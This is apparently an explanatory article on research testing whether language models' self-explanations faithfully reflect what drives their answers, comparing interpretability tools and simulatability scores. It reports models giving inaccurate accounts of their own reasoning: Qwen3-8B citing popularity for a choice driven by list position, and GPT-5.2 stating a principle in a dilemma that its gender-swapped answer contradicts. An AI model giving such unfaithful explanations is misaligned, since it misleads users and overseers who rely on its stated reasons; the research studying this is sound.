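One response to the bundling problem is to repeat the edit in different words and test whether the effect is stable across versions. About 90% of claims passed this filter, and about 90% passed the check for multiple changes. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after all filtering and balancing.

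### Predicting the result of an edit

The claims can be used to grade explanations, because a good explanation of a behavior should help someone predict which edits will change it. Karvonen and colleagues gave three language models a conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. The models could also consult one of three tools that read Gemma's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about the activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labeled features. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

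| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. The tools' output often included both the edited feature and the behavior but rarely connected them. The causal link appeared in the natural-language autoencoder's output for three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior. Removing the filters did not change the result, but the study covered only behaviors that a prompt edit could test, and the tools may be more useful for other questions.

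Two Qwen models' own explanations did not help predict the results. After training on CHIVE's explanations, the models wrote new ones that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

A model can also give the wrong cause in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and wrote in its reasoning that it did so because the show was popular. When the system moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it only four times.

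### Edits that are too small or too odd

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, obtained better results for self-explanations with a different kind of edit. They object that most tests change one concept at a time, which provides little evidence of how a model combines several, and that some edits produce impossible or unlikely cases. When they applied an earlier method to medical and employment records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later, and an executive earning under $3,000 a month. A model's answer to such a case may be little guide to how it handles real ones.

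Instead of writing edits, they looked for existing records that differ from the original in one or two features. Fixed templates turned the records into text, so the wording otherwise stayed the same. This gave 6,000 pairs on topics such as heart disease and income, and generated moral dilemmas supplied another 1,000. (The employee records are themselves synthetic, so they are a weaker guarantee of realism.)

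Each of 18 models answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the neighboring question, with and without the explanation. If *A* is their accuracy without it and *B* their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

(B − A) / (1 − A),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 / 27.5 = 35%. The gain was positive for every model, ranging from 11% to 37%. Results varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the moral dilemmas, where all four Gemma 3 models' explanations made predictions worse.

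Part of the improvement came from reducing one kind of error. Without explanations, the predictors often wrongly predicted that the answer would change. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, which makes the contrast with Karvonen and colleagues' results less sharp. Predicting a yes-or-no answer from a short list of features is also a simpler task than explaining odd behavior in a long conversation.

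Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the gain. The models' own explanations kept a statistically clear advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models were explaining their own answers, which they may have reached in different ways. Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter comparison, training two models on the same data about one of them. The other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model itself did.

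Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The edit changed only gender, but it tested the explanation severely because the stated principle clearly implied that the car should go straight both times.
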